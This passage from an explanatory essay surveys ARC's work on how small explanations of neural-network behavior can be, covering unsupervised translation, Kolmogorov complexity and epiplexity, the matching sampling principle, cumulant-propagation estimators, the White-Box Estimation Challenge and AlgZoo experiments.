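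So the reply answers Matolcsi on the clearest cases, and on the others it offers a plan that ARC hasn't tested. The researcher expects a test to be quick once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. In 2025, another ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application can avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. Matolcsi gave ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of working. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. One of those goals is to separate "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery".

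### A translator without a dictionary

Some judgments about the world seem to rest on all the data at once. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), Christiano imagines training a language model on large amounts of text in English and in Klingon, which stands for an alien language. The texts are not translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages. The model becomes fluent in both, so it has presumably learned a lot about what Klingon words mean. We want it to translate for us.

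Suppose the model translates the Klingon word "qapla" as "great success". It is trivial to check that the model gives this translation, but harder to check that the translation is right. People can't reward the better of two translations, because they don't know Klingon. Having two AIs debate the question, with one arguing for "minor success", doesn't help much either. They could cite phrases in which "qapla" appears, but each phrase is only weak evidence, and they have to agree on what its other words mean to interpret it.

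The argument grows quickly. As a rough example, suppose each phrase independently favors "great" over "minor" by odds of 21 to 20. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 then takes 95 phrases, which is still a fairly short argument. But if each phrase contains ten other words that are just as uncertain, there are 950 more words to settle. At 95 phrases each, that takes about 90,000 phrases, all of which contain further words. Many of these words will be repeats, so the true number is smaller. But the argument soon draws on much of the corpus, and some of it depends on the meaning of "qapla" itself.

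A short argument could instead cite a few telling passages. That might be enough for some words, for example if a Klingon author lists the words for success in order of size. But if the evidence is noisy, either debater can pick passages that favor their side. A program could prevent this by drawing passages at random, though it would still have to interpret them. The model may not be able to name the relevant passages anyway. Christiano points out that people who can translate between Spanish and English don't remember all the texts that gave them their sense of a particular word.

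The argument could also cite a dictionary, which is long but can be reused for every sentence. Then we have to ask what supports the dictionary, which would also leave out a lot, since people translate badly with only a Spanish-English dictionary.

A third option is to cite a test. Christiano suggests training a helper model that explains Klingon phrases to a person, who uses the explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon text. Better guesses indicate a better helper, so the argument can cite the helper's score on text it hasn't seen, which is very short. But the helper may be as large as the original model. Christiano warns that it could be just another copy of that model, and calls the idea a vague hope.

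A high score doesn't guarantee correct meanings, either. A commenter on the post points out that the helper could tell the person which word comes next, or describe the text wrongly in a way that happens to suggest the right word. A helper that confuses "left" and "right" could also score almost as well as one that doesn't, because most sentences in an English text would make just as much sense with the two words swapped. The text reveals which is which only through small asymmetries, such as most people being right-handed, and we don't know which hand most Klingons favor.

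Debate theorists have also noticed this case. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes considers the hope that debaters can usually support what they know with an honest argument that is compact and stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small errors in its parts don't change the conclusion. Barnes thinks counterexamples, such as unsupervised translation, are easy to find but may be relatively rare.

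In 2020, Christiano instead expected such cases to become more common as models learn from their own experience. One example is a model that reports an intuition that a certain business plan will make a lot of money. We could wait to see whether the plan makes money, although that wouldn't show how it did. There is no similar outcome to check the model's answer about the Klingon word "qapla" against.

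## How small could an explanation be in principle?

A judgment like the translation of "qapla" may draw on much of what a model has learned. An explanation that supports many such judgments would then have to cover most of the model, and might be as large as the weights.

A counting argument seems to support the same conclusion. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and each needs its own description. If every description marks its own end, so that a computer can stop reading there, at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ descriptions have n − c bits or fewer. So at most one string in 2ᶜ has a description at least c bits shorter than the string itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in explaining what makes a string random. If a model's weights take up 160 billion bits, fewer than one in a million strings of that length have a description even 20 bits shorter.

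But the argument is about strings picked at random, and training doesn't pick weights that way. If we replaced a trained network's weights with random bits, its outputs would be nonsense. The trained weights are therefore an unusual string, though we can't work out how unusual by counting.

Incompressible weights are not always hard to explain either. An explanation has to describe structure, and random weights have very little. They almost never have a shorter description, yet ARC's estimator for wide random networks beats sampling without using any explanation.

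### Weights, judgments and behaviors

Some of the information in a file of weights has no effect on the model's judgments. For example, if we reorder the 4,096 neurons in a layer and rearrange their connections to match, every output stays the same. The file therefore uses about 43,000 bits to specify an order that doesn't matter. Leaving out those bits barely shortens the file, since a layer of this width can easily have 268 million bits of weights.

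We might save much more if we only want judgments that are close to the model's. If nobody minds whether a chess network gives White a 70% or 71% chance of winning, rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 might be good enough and would cut the file to a quarter of its size.

Explaining one behavior is a different task from compressing the whole model. In an example from ARC, the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. We can state this behavior in one line, and the explanation can leave out whatever the model learned about chemistry. But the explanation should let a program work out the correlation from the model's structure, whereas a compressed copy only lets us run the model and count how often the two words appear together. Compressing the weights well therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation, and some behaviors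 may be easy to explain even in a model that is hard to compress.

### AlphaZero's short description

AlphaZero's training recipe is a short description of its weights, partly because it includes no human games. Suppose the code for the rules and the learning algorithm takes 100 kilobytes and the weights take 50 megabytes. The code and a random seed would then describe the weights in about a 500th of the space.

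The seed is a short number from which the computer generates every random choice in training, such as the starting weights. Running the code with the original seed reproduces the weights exactly. A different seed would produce different weights that probably play about as well, but might give White 68% in a position where the original gives 70%. So we need the seed to reproduce these particular weights, but perhaps not to get judgments within a few points of the original ones.

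But using the description means repeating the training, which took thousands of hours on TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks). A program that plays out every continuation would be even shorter, but far slower. The network is much longer than either program, but it evaluates a position in a fraction of a second. Finzi and colleagues see this as a common pattern, in which an observer with less computing power needs a longer description to predict equally well.

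If an estimator already has the weights, a short description of how to rebuild them is useful only for what it shows about where they came from. ARC proposes adding advice, in the form of longer programs that run faster, so that the estimator can use this information with less computation. The most obvious advice, a saved copy of the network from halfway through training, is as large as the finished network and saves only half of the work. Better advice would have to summarize what the network had learned by then. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such advice.

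### Language models and their text

For a language model, the training recipe includes the training text, which may be larger than the weights. Suppose a model with ten billion weights trains on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Finzi and colleagues use a published scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. Under this formula, even a model with unlimited size and training text would have about 2.4 bits (1.69 nats) of uncertainty per token. The trillion tokens therefore take at least 2.4 trillion bits to store, or about 300 gigabytes, while the weights take 20 gigabytes. The recipe would be shorter than the weights only if the model had trained on fewer than about 66 billion tokens.

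However, most of those 2.4 trillion bits are details that the model never learns, such as which of several equally good words an author chose. Finzi and colleagues describe a way to leave these details out. A "student" network trains on text generated by a "teacher" network, and the description records only the information needed to identify that text for someone who already has the student. This takes very few bits when the two networks make nearly the same predictions. Anyone with the description can replay the student's training and recover its weights.

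A cruder method in the same paper gives a rough idea of the saving by adding up how much the model's error falls during training. When we apply it to the scaling law, we get about 90 billion bits for our ten-billion-weight model, a little over half the size of the weights. Finzi and colleagues warn that this method isn't rigorous and usually gives a figure several times higher than the student-and-teacher method does.

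But this description has the same drawback as AlphaZero's. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, and running the model takes two, so replaying a trillion tokens of training takes as much computation as processing three trillion tokens with the finished model. Anyone with that much computing power could learn a great deal about the model by running it.

### Structure, noise and time

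The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the same measure for programs that also receive y as an input.

Suppose y is a model and x is its average output over all inputs of n bits. A few lines of code can run the model on all 2ⁿ inputs and take the average, so K(x|y) is tiny. The same is true of any number we can calculate from the model by brute force. With unlimited time, an estimator would therefore need no explanation, so asking how small an explanation can be only makes sense once we limit the estimator's time.

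Kolmogorov complexity also counts noise and structure together. The thousand random phone numbers from the earlier example have a complexity of about 33,000 bits, although "a thousand random phone numbers" fully describes their structure. Sophistication measures only the structure. The sophistication of a string x is the complexity of the simplest set S in which x is a typical member, meaning that K(x|S) is within a few bits of log₂|S|, the number of bits needed to specify a random member of S. For the phone numbers, S is the set of all lists of a thousand ten-digit numbers, so the sophistication is very small. It is also very small for a string whose first 500 bits are random and whose next 500 bits repeat them. That string has a complexity of about 500 bits, but a short sentence can describe the set it belongs to.

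Sophistication is closer to what we want from an explanation, and ARC expects advice to resemble some form of it. But an argument for one judgment may still depend on the noise. For example, the judgment that a certain person's number ends in 7 depends entirely on a digit that sophistication treats as noise. The explanation doesn't have to contain that digit, though, because the estimator can read it from the model's weights.

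A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that nobody can prove a large trained network has no short explanation in this sense. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than L. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, and point out that the same limit applies to sophistication. Almost all strings of 160 billion bits have a complexity close to 160 billion, but nobody can prove this about any particular one.

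The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. In principle, we could find it by running every short program for t steps. AlphaZero's weights have low complexity if t allows thousands of TPU hours, and probably much higher complexity if t allows only a second.

The definition of sophistication has no time limit either, so an object can count as simple even if using its short description takes an enormous amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure with a time limit, called epiplexity. For each program that can predict a body of data within the limit, they add the program's length to the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program with the smallest total. The total resembles the one in surprise accounting, but epiplexity leaves out the corrections.

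A short, fast description can exist even if no one can find it. A cryptographic random-number generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a billion bits in seconds, and the generator and seed together are a short description of the output. But under standard assumptions in cryptography, an observer without the seed can't tell the output from true randomness in any reasonable time, so for that observer it has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Cryptographers believe they can hide a program's structure in much the same way.

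Older theory connects size and time more tightly, but only for time limits that no computer will ever reach. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) compares the size of a program that models a string's structure with the time such a program takes, which is roughly what Charles Bennett called logical depth. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that, in the right coordinates, time-bounded complexity and sophistication trace out the same curve for a given string, up to a small error. But those coordinates measure time with B(k), the largest number that a k-bit program can output, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. We therefore can't use the equivalence to work out how long an explanation of AlphaZero must be for us to use it within an hour.

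### An explanation larger than the system

ARC had hoped that explanations would always be smaller than the models they explain. Christiano found a problem with this in Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

Suppose we start a large Game of Life grid at random, and notice after many steps that two small arrangements of cells, A and B, appear together more often than chance would predict. The reason might be a glider, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so the explanation has to describe them. According to Christiano's post for ARC, the rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but some correlations may be explainable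 only by a particular pattern of 250 cells. Specifying such a pattern takes up to 250 bits, and other patterns could be arbitrarily large, while the rules stay the same size.

We could simulate the whole grid instead of using the pattern, but this may take too long. Finzi and colleagues expect that an observer who doesn't have time to run the simulation has to learn what kinds of objects appear on the grid, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. They also expect the number of relevant patterns to increase with the size of the grid, though they haven't proved this for the Game of Life.

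Christiano's answer is that an explanation like this doesn't have to be stored, because it is cheap to find. A glider can only cause a noticeable correlation if gliders appear often, and if they appear often in a random grid, a search through random patches will soon come across one. For example, say each cell starts alive with probability one half. A particular glider in the middle of an otherwise empty 5-by-5 square turns up in about one patch in 2²⁵, or 34 million. Following 34 million random patches of 25 cells for four steps takes about 3.4 billion cell updates. Running a grid of a billion cells for a thousand steps takes a trillion, about 300 times as many. (Most gliders in a real grid form later, out of the debris of other patterns, which makes them easier still to find.)

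The same reasoning applies to the 250-cell pattern. If it arises only by chance, we would have to try about 2²⁵⁰ (roughly 10⁷⁵) random patches to find it, but the pattern would matter only in a grid with about that many patches. If the grid produces the pattern from simpler beginnings, the search can produce it the same way.

This works well for patterns that arise from random starting conditions. If someone placed a rare 250-cell machine on the grid by hand, a random search would never find it. But the starting grid is then part of the system we want to explain, and its description includes the machine. A trained network is more like the grid with the hand-placed machine, because training puts structures into the weights that would almost never arise by chance. Christiano hopes that a program could find these structures by following the training process.

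### What the matching sampling principle promises

ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) limits both the size of an explanation and the time an estimator may take to use it. It concerns a model with weights θ that takes a context c and an input x, both strings of bits, and returns a number M(c, x). For a given c, the estimator G has to estimate the average of M(c, x) over all x. In chess, c could be a position, and x could be the random choices that two programs make when they play on from it. If M returns 1 when White wins and 0 otherwise, the average is White's chance of winning.

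In ARC's main version, the principle states that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε above zero:

- G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time for one run of the model.
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the model's output. In symbols, E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
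- G is mechanistic.

Here |π| and |θ| are lengths in bits, E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and O(...) means "at most a constant times".

The limits on time and error match what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. With ε = 0.01, that means playing 10,000 games. If White wins 70% of them, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the typical error is √(0.21/10,000), or about 0.46 percentage points. Given the right π, G has to be about this accurate on average, in the time it takes to play a constant multiple of 10,000 games, without assuming that unplayed games will resemble played ones.

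Another example from ARC shows what goes into π and what G computes. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of all inputs, although a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. Only ten of the input bits affect the output, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 for only 49% of their 1,024 combinations. π identifies the ten relevant bits, which takes 44 bits if they could be any ten of the hundred. π omits the 49% because only chance explains it. G computes that figure by trying all 1,024 combinations, whereas sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference from 50%.

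If G's time limit allows only 512 combinations, it counts half of the rest as ones and half as zeros. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects the estimator to be only slightly better than sampling in many cases, as it is here, which is why the general principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.

### Why the contexts are random

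Random contexts prevent π from just containing the answer, because π would need a table with an answer for every context, and that table quickly becomes too large as contexts get longer. An answer to the nearest percentage point takes about seven bits. If the model has 160 billion bits of weights and π may be equally large, π can hold the answers for every context of up to 34 bits, so contexts must be longer than that to rule out a table. Specifying one of 10⁴⁴ chess positions takes about 146 bits, so a table of every position would be far too large.

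G only has to be accurate on average over these contexts. ARC explains that it can't require accuracy on every context, because a context might be the code of a program that the model runs. To meet that requirement, G would have to estimate the behavior of even the most difficult program anyone could write, using an explanation prepared before the program was known.

The MSP limits only G's average squared error. If one context in a million is unusual, G's squared error on it can be up to a million times that limit. The MSP therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate answer when a user picks a position because it looks strange, rather than at random.

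### No larger than the model, up to a constant

The bound |π| ≤ O(|θ|) allows an explanation even ten times as large as the model, as long as the same multiple works for all settings of the weights. So even if the MSP is true, it neither guarantees nor rules out an explanation much smaller than the model, since it only sets an upper limit. In the circuit example, 44 bits were enough, and random networks need none.

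ARC's practical reason for the bound is that it wants to learn π alongside θ using a similar amount of compute. It also argues that an object with much more structure than its size could account for would be an "outrageous coincidence". We can see why by counting. Suppose that before looking at a model, we predict a set of patterns with a total surprise of s bits. A random model has all of them with probability 2⁻ˢ, and there are 2^|θ| possible models, so we should expect about 2^(|θ| − s) models to have them. If s is 20 bits larger than |θ|, the expected number is less than one millionth.

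This is persuasive for patterns that someone built into the weights, but it leaves out the time needed to work out other patterns. A glider's behavior in the Game of Life is no coincidence, because it follows from the rules, but working it out takes time. The MSP allows for this in two ways. G can search for gliders while it runs, since its time limit increases with the time the model takes. And because each architecture has its own estimator, whoever designs G for the Game of Life can build in facts about gliders, which then don't count toward the size of π. This makes the principle easier to satisfy, but it also means that a checker may need more than π.

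ARC considers a stricter case in which the architecture is a universal computer and θ is any program that stops within a million steps. A single estimator then has to work for every such program, so nobody can tailor it to one. The rules of the Game of Life would be part of θ, and any information about gliders that G needs would have to fit into π or take little enough computation to find. An estimator that worked in this case would also work for every other architecture, with only a fixed increase in the size of θ.

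One of ARC's ideas for proving the principle is to use a compressed version of the model θ as the explanation π, which would make explanations smaller than models. The compressed version must be significantly shorter than θ and must rebuild θ in time proportional to θ's length. This time limit excludes AlphaZero's training recipe. ARC hopes that any structure that would make an estimator inaccurate also makes such a compression possible. If so, a model that nobody can compress this way needs no explanation, and one estimator could handle all such models. For any other model, a program would check the compression and then apply the estimator to the compressed version.

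This would guarantee a smaller explanation, but perhaps not a much smaller one. If the best fast compression of our 160-billion-bit model saved 40%, π would still have 96 billion bits. ARC thinks the approach is promising enough to explore, but hasn't shown that it works.

The MSP is also a conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. Matolcsi doubts that, even in mathematics, every surprising fact has a reasonably short explanation.

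### One explanation for many questions

In the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, the ARC researcher applies the bound to a network with a trillion parameters. ARC hopes for a single explanation, also with roughly a trillion parameters, which a program could use to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need about another n bits of advice. The explanation leaves out details without any structure, because the estimator handles them by taking more time on the question.

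The estimator needs the extra advice because someone can choose a question on which it happens to fail. Suppose coincidences make it wrong on one question in a million. Anyone who searches through a million questions will probably find a bad one. But identifying one question among a million takes only about 20 bits, so about 20 bits of advice should be enough to flag the exception.

This advice is tiny compared with the shared explanation. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. A 1,000-token question from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600 bits, roughly a billionth as much. If people ask a billion questions, each question's share of the two terabytes is 16,000 bits, about as long as the question itself.

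So once the large explanation exists, the additional argument for one judgment can be very small. Using it may still take a lot of computation, because the estimator may have to read most of the two terabytes to answer a question, just as the network uses most of its weights. The additional argument is also convincing only to someone who already trusts the shared explanation. A person can't read two terabytes, and ARC's estimator uses the explanation without verifying it. If the explanation is wrong about some mechanism in the network, every judgment that relies on that mechanism loses its support.

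It is also easier to cheat with a short piece of advice than with a long explanation. The advice for a question about one chess position would be allowed about 146 bits, and "White wins 70% of the time" takes only seven, so the advice could just state the answer. ARC introduced random contexts to prevent this. We can't detect it from the advice's length. We would need a rule that the advice must describe something about how the network and its opponent play, and ARC doesn't yet have a formal definition of "mechanistic" that would provide such a rule.

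## What do measurements on neural networks show?

In theory, an explanation could be anywhere from empty to a few times larger than the model. Researchers have tried to narrow this range by explaining real networks, but so far most of those networks have been tiny or untrained.

### Proofs about a tiny transformer

In an early attempt, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to find the largest of k numbers (the "max-of-k" task). They then constructed several formal proofs that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure.

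The longest proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy. If there were 64 possible numbers and each input contained four of them, this would take 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. The shortest proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0%. Between these, a proof that uses more of the network's structure can give a better guarantee for the same length. But according to ARC's summary of the results, the best available guarantee gets weaker as the proofs get shorter.

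The length of a proof here mostly means the time it takes to check. The instruction "try every input" fits on one line, but checking the proof requires working through all 17 million cases.

The shorter proofs are weaker because they assume the worst case for every interaction they don't examine. Suppose a proof skips 100 small interactions, each of which shifts the same network score up or down by 0.1. The proof has to allow for a total shift of 10. If we instead assume the directions are independent, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 1.

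Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of this kind for the same network. It roughly follows one of the intermediate proofs, but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were, but they are not guaranteed to hold.

So for this network, a short argument can be much more accurate if we allow it to be heuristic. We can't infer from this experiment how long such an argument would be for a large model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, which is too many to check. ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks.

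### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are random. The networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* have n neurons in each layer. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. ARC's estimator does this without running the network.

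The estimator instead works out how values are distributed one layer at a time. If a neuron's total follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a formula gives an average output of about 0.70. This is higher than 0.5 because the neuron replaces negative totals with 0. The totals in the next layer are weighted sums of outputs like this one, so we can calculate their averages too. In a wide network, these totals also approximately follow a bell curve, because each is a sum of hundreds of nearly independent terms.

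To correct for the difference, the estimator uses cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution is from one. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some order K and ignores almost everything above that. Its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width, so with K = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth. When ARC removed two corrections it had derived from theory, the error stopped shrinking with width.

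ARC proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the estimator needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers networks with a slightly different kind of neuron, but ARC tested the method on the kind described above, with 256 neurons per layer. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. Sampling is often faster in running time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize its code for the hardware.

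The estimator is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. ARC used it to estimate how often a value in the last layer exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of around two in a million, the typical error was less than 30% of the true probability. If we instead ran the network 5,695 times on random inputs, there would be about a 99% chance of never seeing such an event.

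### Why random weights need no explanation

For these networks, the explanation π is empty. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, random weights have no structure that π needs to describe. The estimator assumes that the weights are independent draws from a bell curve, but this assumption is part of the algorithm and holds for every network it has to handle.

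The estimator can need a lot of memory even when the explanation is empty. A network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 330,000 weights. The table of third-order cumulants for a single layer has 256³ entries, or about 17 million, which is about 50 times the number of weights. ARC found a compressed form of this table whose size grows with n² instead of n³, where n is the number of neurons in the layer, and this accounts for much of the estimator's advantage over sampling. None of this counts toward the explanation, because the estimator computes it from the weights.

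ARC expects that trained networks will need advice. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important than they are in a random network, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that the advice could specify which of these cumulants to track. The size of the explanation would depend on how many cumulants matter. In the four-layer network, there are about 11 million ways to choose three neurons from the same layer, so identifying one group takes about 23 bits. If a thousand groups matter, identifying them takes about 23,000 bits, compared with 5.2 million for the weights at 16 bits each. But if a tenth of all groups matter, even the most compact list takes about as many bits as the weights.

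In one small experiment, ARC trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, using the estimator's calculations instead of samples. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC thinks this may be because the estimator is only reliable for random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns.

### Other random problems

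ARC has applied similar methods to other random problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of conditions like "A or B or not C", all of which must hold. Each condition holds for 7/8 of assignments, so if 50 conditions were independent, they would all hold for (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.13%, of assignments. But conditions that share a variable are not independent. "A or B or C" and "A or D or E" both hold for 78.1% of assignments, while multiplying 7/8 by 7/8 gives 76.6%.

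ARC's estimator adds one condition at a time and keeps a simplified description of the assignments that satisfy every condition so far. An exact description would soon become enormous, so after each condition the estimator drops the details least likely to matter later. It can identify those details because the distribution of the remaining conditions is known. If an opponent chose those conditions to exploit what the estimator drops, the estimate could be badly wrong, and someone would have to supply the missing details as advice.

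The same approach can also estimate the chance that every neuron in a random layer is active at once. In both cases, the estimator roughly matches or outperforms sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC has made less progress on a third problem, estimating the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. The permanent is the number of ways to pair each row with a different column so that every pair meets at a one.

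ARC had also hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that, roughly, adds up an estimator's squared errors as the computing budget grows. For sampling the total is infinite, because the squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Hilton and colleagues conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always make the total finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup over sampling.

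They found estimators with this speedup for several problems, including random logical formulas. One estimator, for a chain of linear operations, works for any operations, not only random ones. But in December 2026 they reported that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

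### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC invited others to improve on its estimators for random networks in a contest on AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best algorithms would be mechanistic.

This prediction failed in Phase 1. Each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons, with 2.1 million weights. Contestants could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

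Many of these methods replaced random inputs with a carefully spaced set. For example, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used the same evenly spread inputs for every network and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Better spacing can add little more. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of contestants' write-ups, reports a proof by the contestant kaileh57 about an idealized, infinitely wide version of these networks. The proof shows that no fixed set of the same size, with positive weights on the inputs, can improve on the best known set by more than about 0.02%.

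Mechanistic methods did much worse on networks this deep. Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator had almost eight times the squared error of evenly spaced inputs on the same networks, even though it was a large improvement on ARC's third-order method. The team did better by combining mechanistic estimation with sampling. It calculated the distribution of values in the ninth layer mechanistically, compared this with the values in its samples, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

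The poor results fit a conjecture in ARC's paper that the squared error grows with depth roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n was 1/64 in ARC's own four-layer tests and 1/8 in Phase 1. With K = 3, the squared error in Phase 1 would be 512 times as large, ignoring constant factors.

To make cumulant propagation more competitive, AIcrowd changed the networks for Phase 2 to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which brought L/n back to 1/64. The budget was still about 65,000 runs. This time, mechanistic methods did very well. In September, while the phase was still open, *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) described an estimator based on third-order cumulants that ranked around tenth of 139. By the contestant's own measurements, it scored about 200 times better than sampling.

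This contestant also measured how far the estimator's running description of the network can shrink. No other result from the contest bears as closely on the question of size. Every layer adds some deviation from a bell curve, and later layers carry it forward. Leaving out the deviation from even one layer made the error about four times as large. But each layer's deviation takes fewer dimensions to describe as it passes through later layers. After four more layers, 384 of the 1,024 dimensions are enough, and after seven, 224 are enough. Using only 256 after four layers raised the error by 22%.

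A set of fourth-order cumulants that takes a lot of compute to calculate was even easier to compress. 504aldo replaced most of the set with a single number per layer, which cut the error almost in half compared with leaving it out. However, 504aldo fitted these numbers to eight example networks and doesn't know why the shortcut works. The shortcut relies on other random networks being like those eight, which is close to the kind of assumption that ARC wants mechanistic estimates to avoid.

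### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

Training makes the problem much harder, even for very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that have learned simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

ARC tries to explain each of these networks by deducing its accuracy from its weights. The practical test is whether the estimate matches sampling. A stricter test is surprise accounting. ARC considers a network fully understood if the explanation's total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

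| Weights | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient | Yes, with about 40 bits of surprise |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as good | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive | No |

The smallest network only has to find the smaller of two numbers. It computes a score of the form a × (first number) − b × (second number), and its answer depends on whether the score is positive or negative. The values of a and b are always positive, but they differ between six regions of possible inputs. ARC's explanation consists of these checks:

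- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1, determine how the regions are arranged. This takes 14 bits.
- In four of the regions, the network is always right as long as the correct one of a and b is larger. This takes one bit per region, or 4 bits.
- In the other two regions, a and b have to be almost equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. This takes 11 bits per region, or 22 bits.

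The small mismatch in the last two regions implies that the network is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC calculated this in a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. At 16 bits per weight, the network is 160 bits, so the 40-bit explanation is a quarter of its size.

But going through the regions one by one quickly becomes impossible, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list the network processes. The weights of the 432-weight network take up 6,912 bits, so an explanation that used one bit per region would be larger than the network once it covered about 7,000 regions. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between regions.

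ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions in the 432-weight network, as interpretability researchers usually do, and found five among the sixteen. One holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the most recent (or zero, if those numbers are all negative). Others combine maxima that leave out a different number. These are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

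Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, which is better than the trained network. But it needs 22 neurons, which means 726 weights in the same layout. So the network that people understand has more weights than the trained one, although hand-picked weights can be simple numbers that take few bits to write down.

ARC couldn't turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to parts of the hand-built network. It also hasn't accounted for the errors in its approximate descriptions of the first five. To match 10,000 samples, an estimate would need to be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy, using around 29 million multiplications. ARC would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough.

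This result is sobering because language models can easily do the same task. However, it is stronger evidence that explanations are hard to find than that they have to be long. There may be an explanation of the 432-weight network that fits in 6,912 bits, the size of the network itself, but that people can't discover by looking at neurons. ARC regards this kind of analysis as a warm-up and wants an algorithm to find the explanations.

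### Stored facts in language models

The compact proofs and AlgZoo are about tiny trained networks, while ARC's estimators and the challenge are about random ones. None of these results measures the size of an argument for a strong model's learned judgment. We can at least work out some limits for language models.

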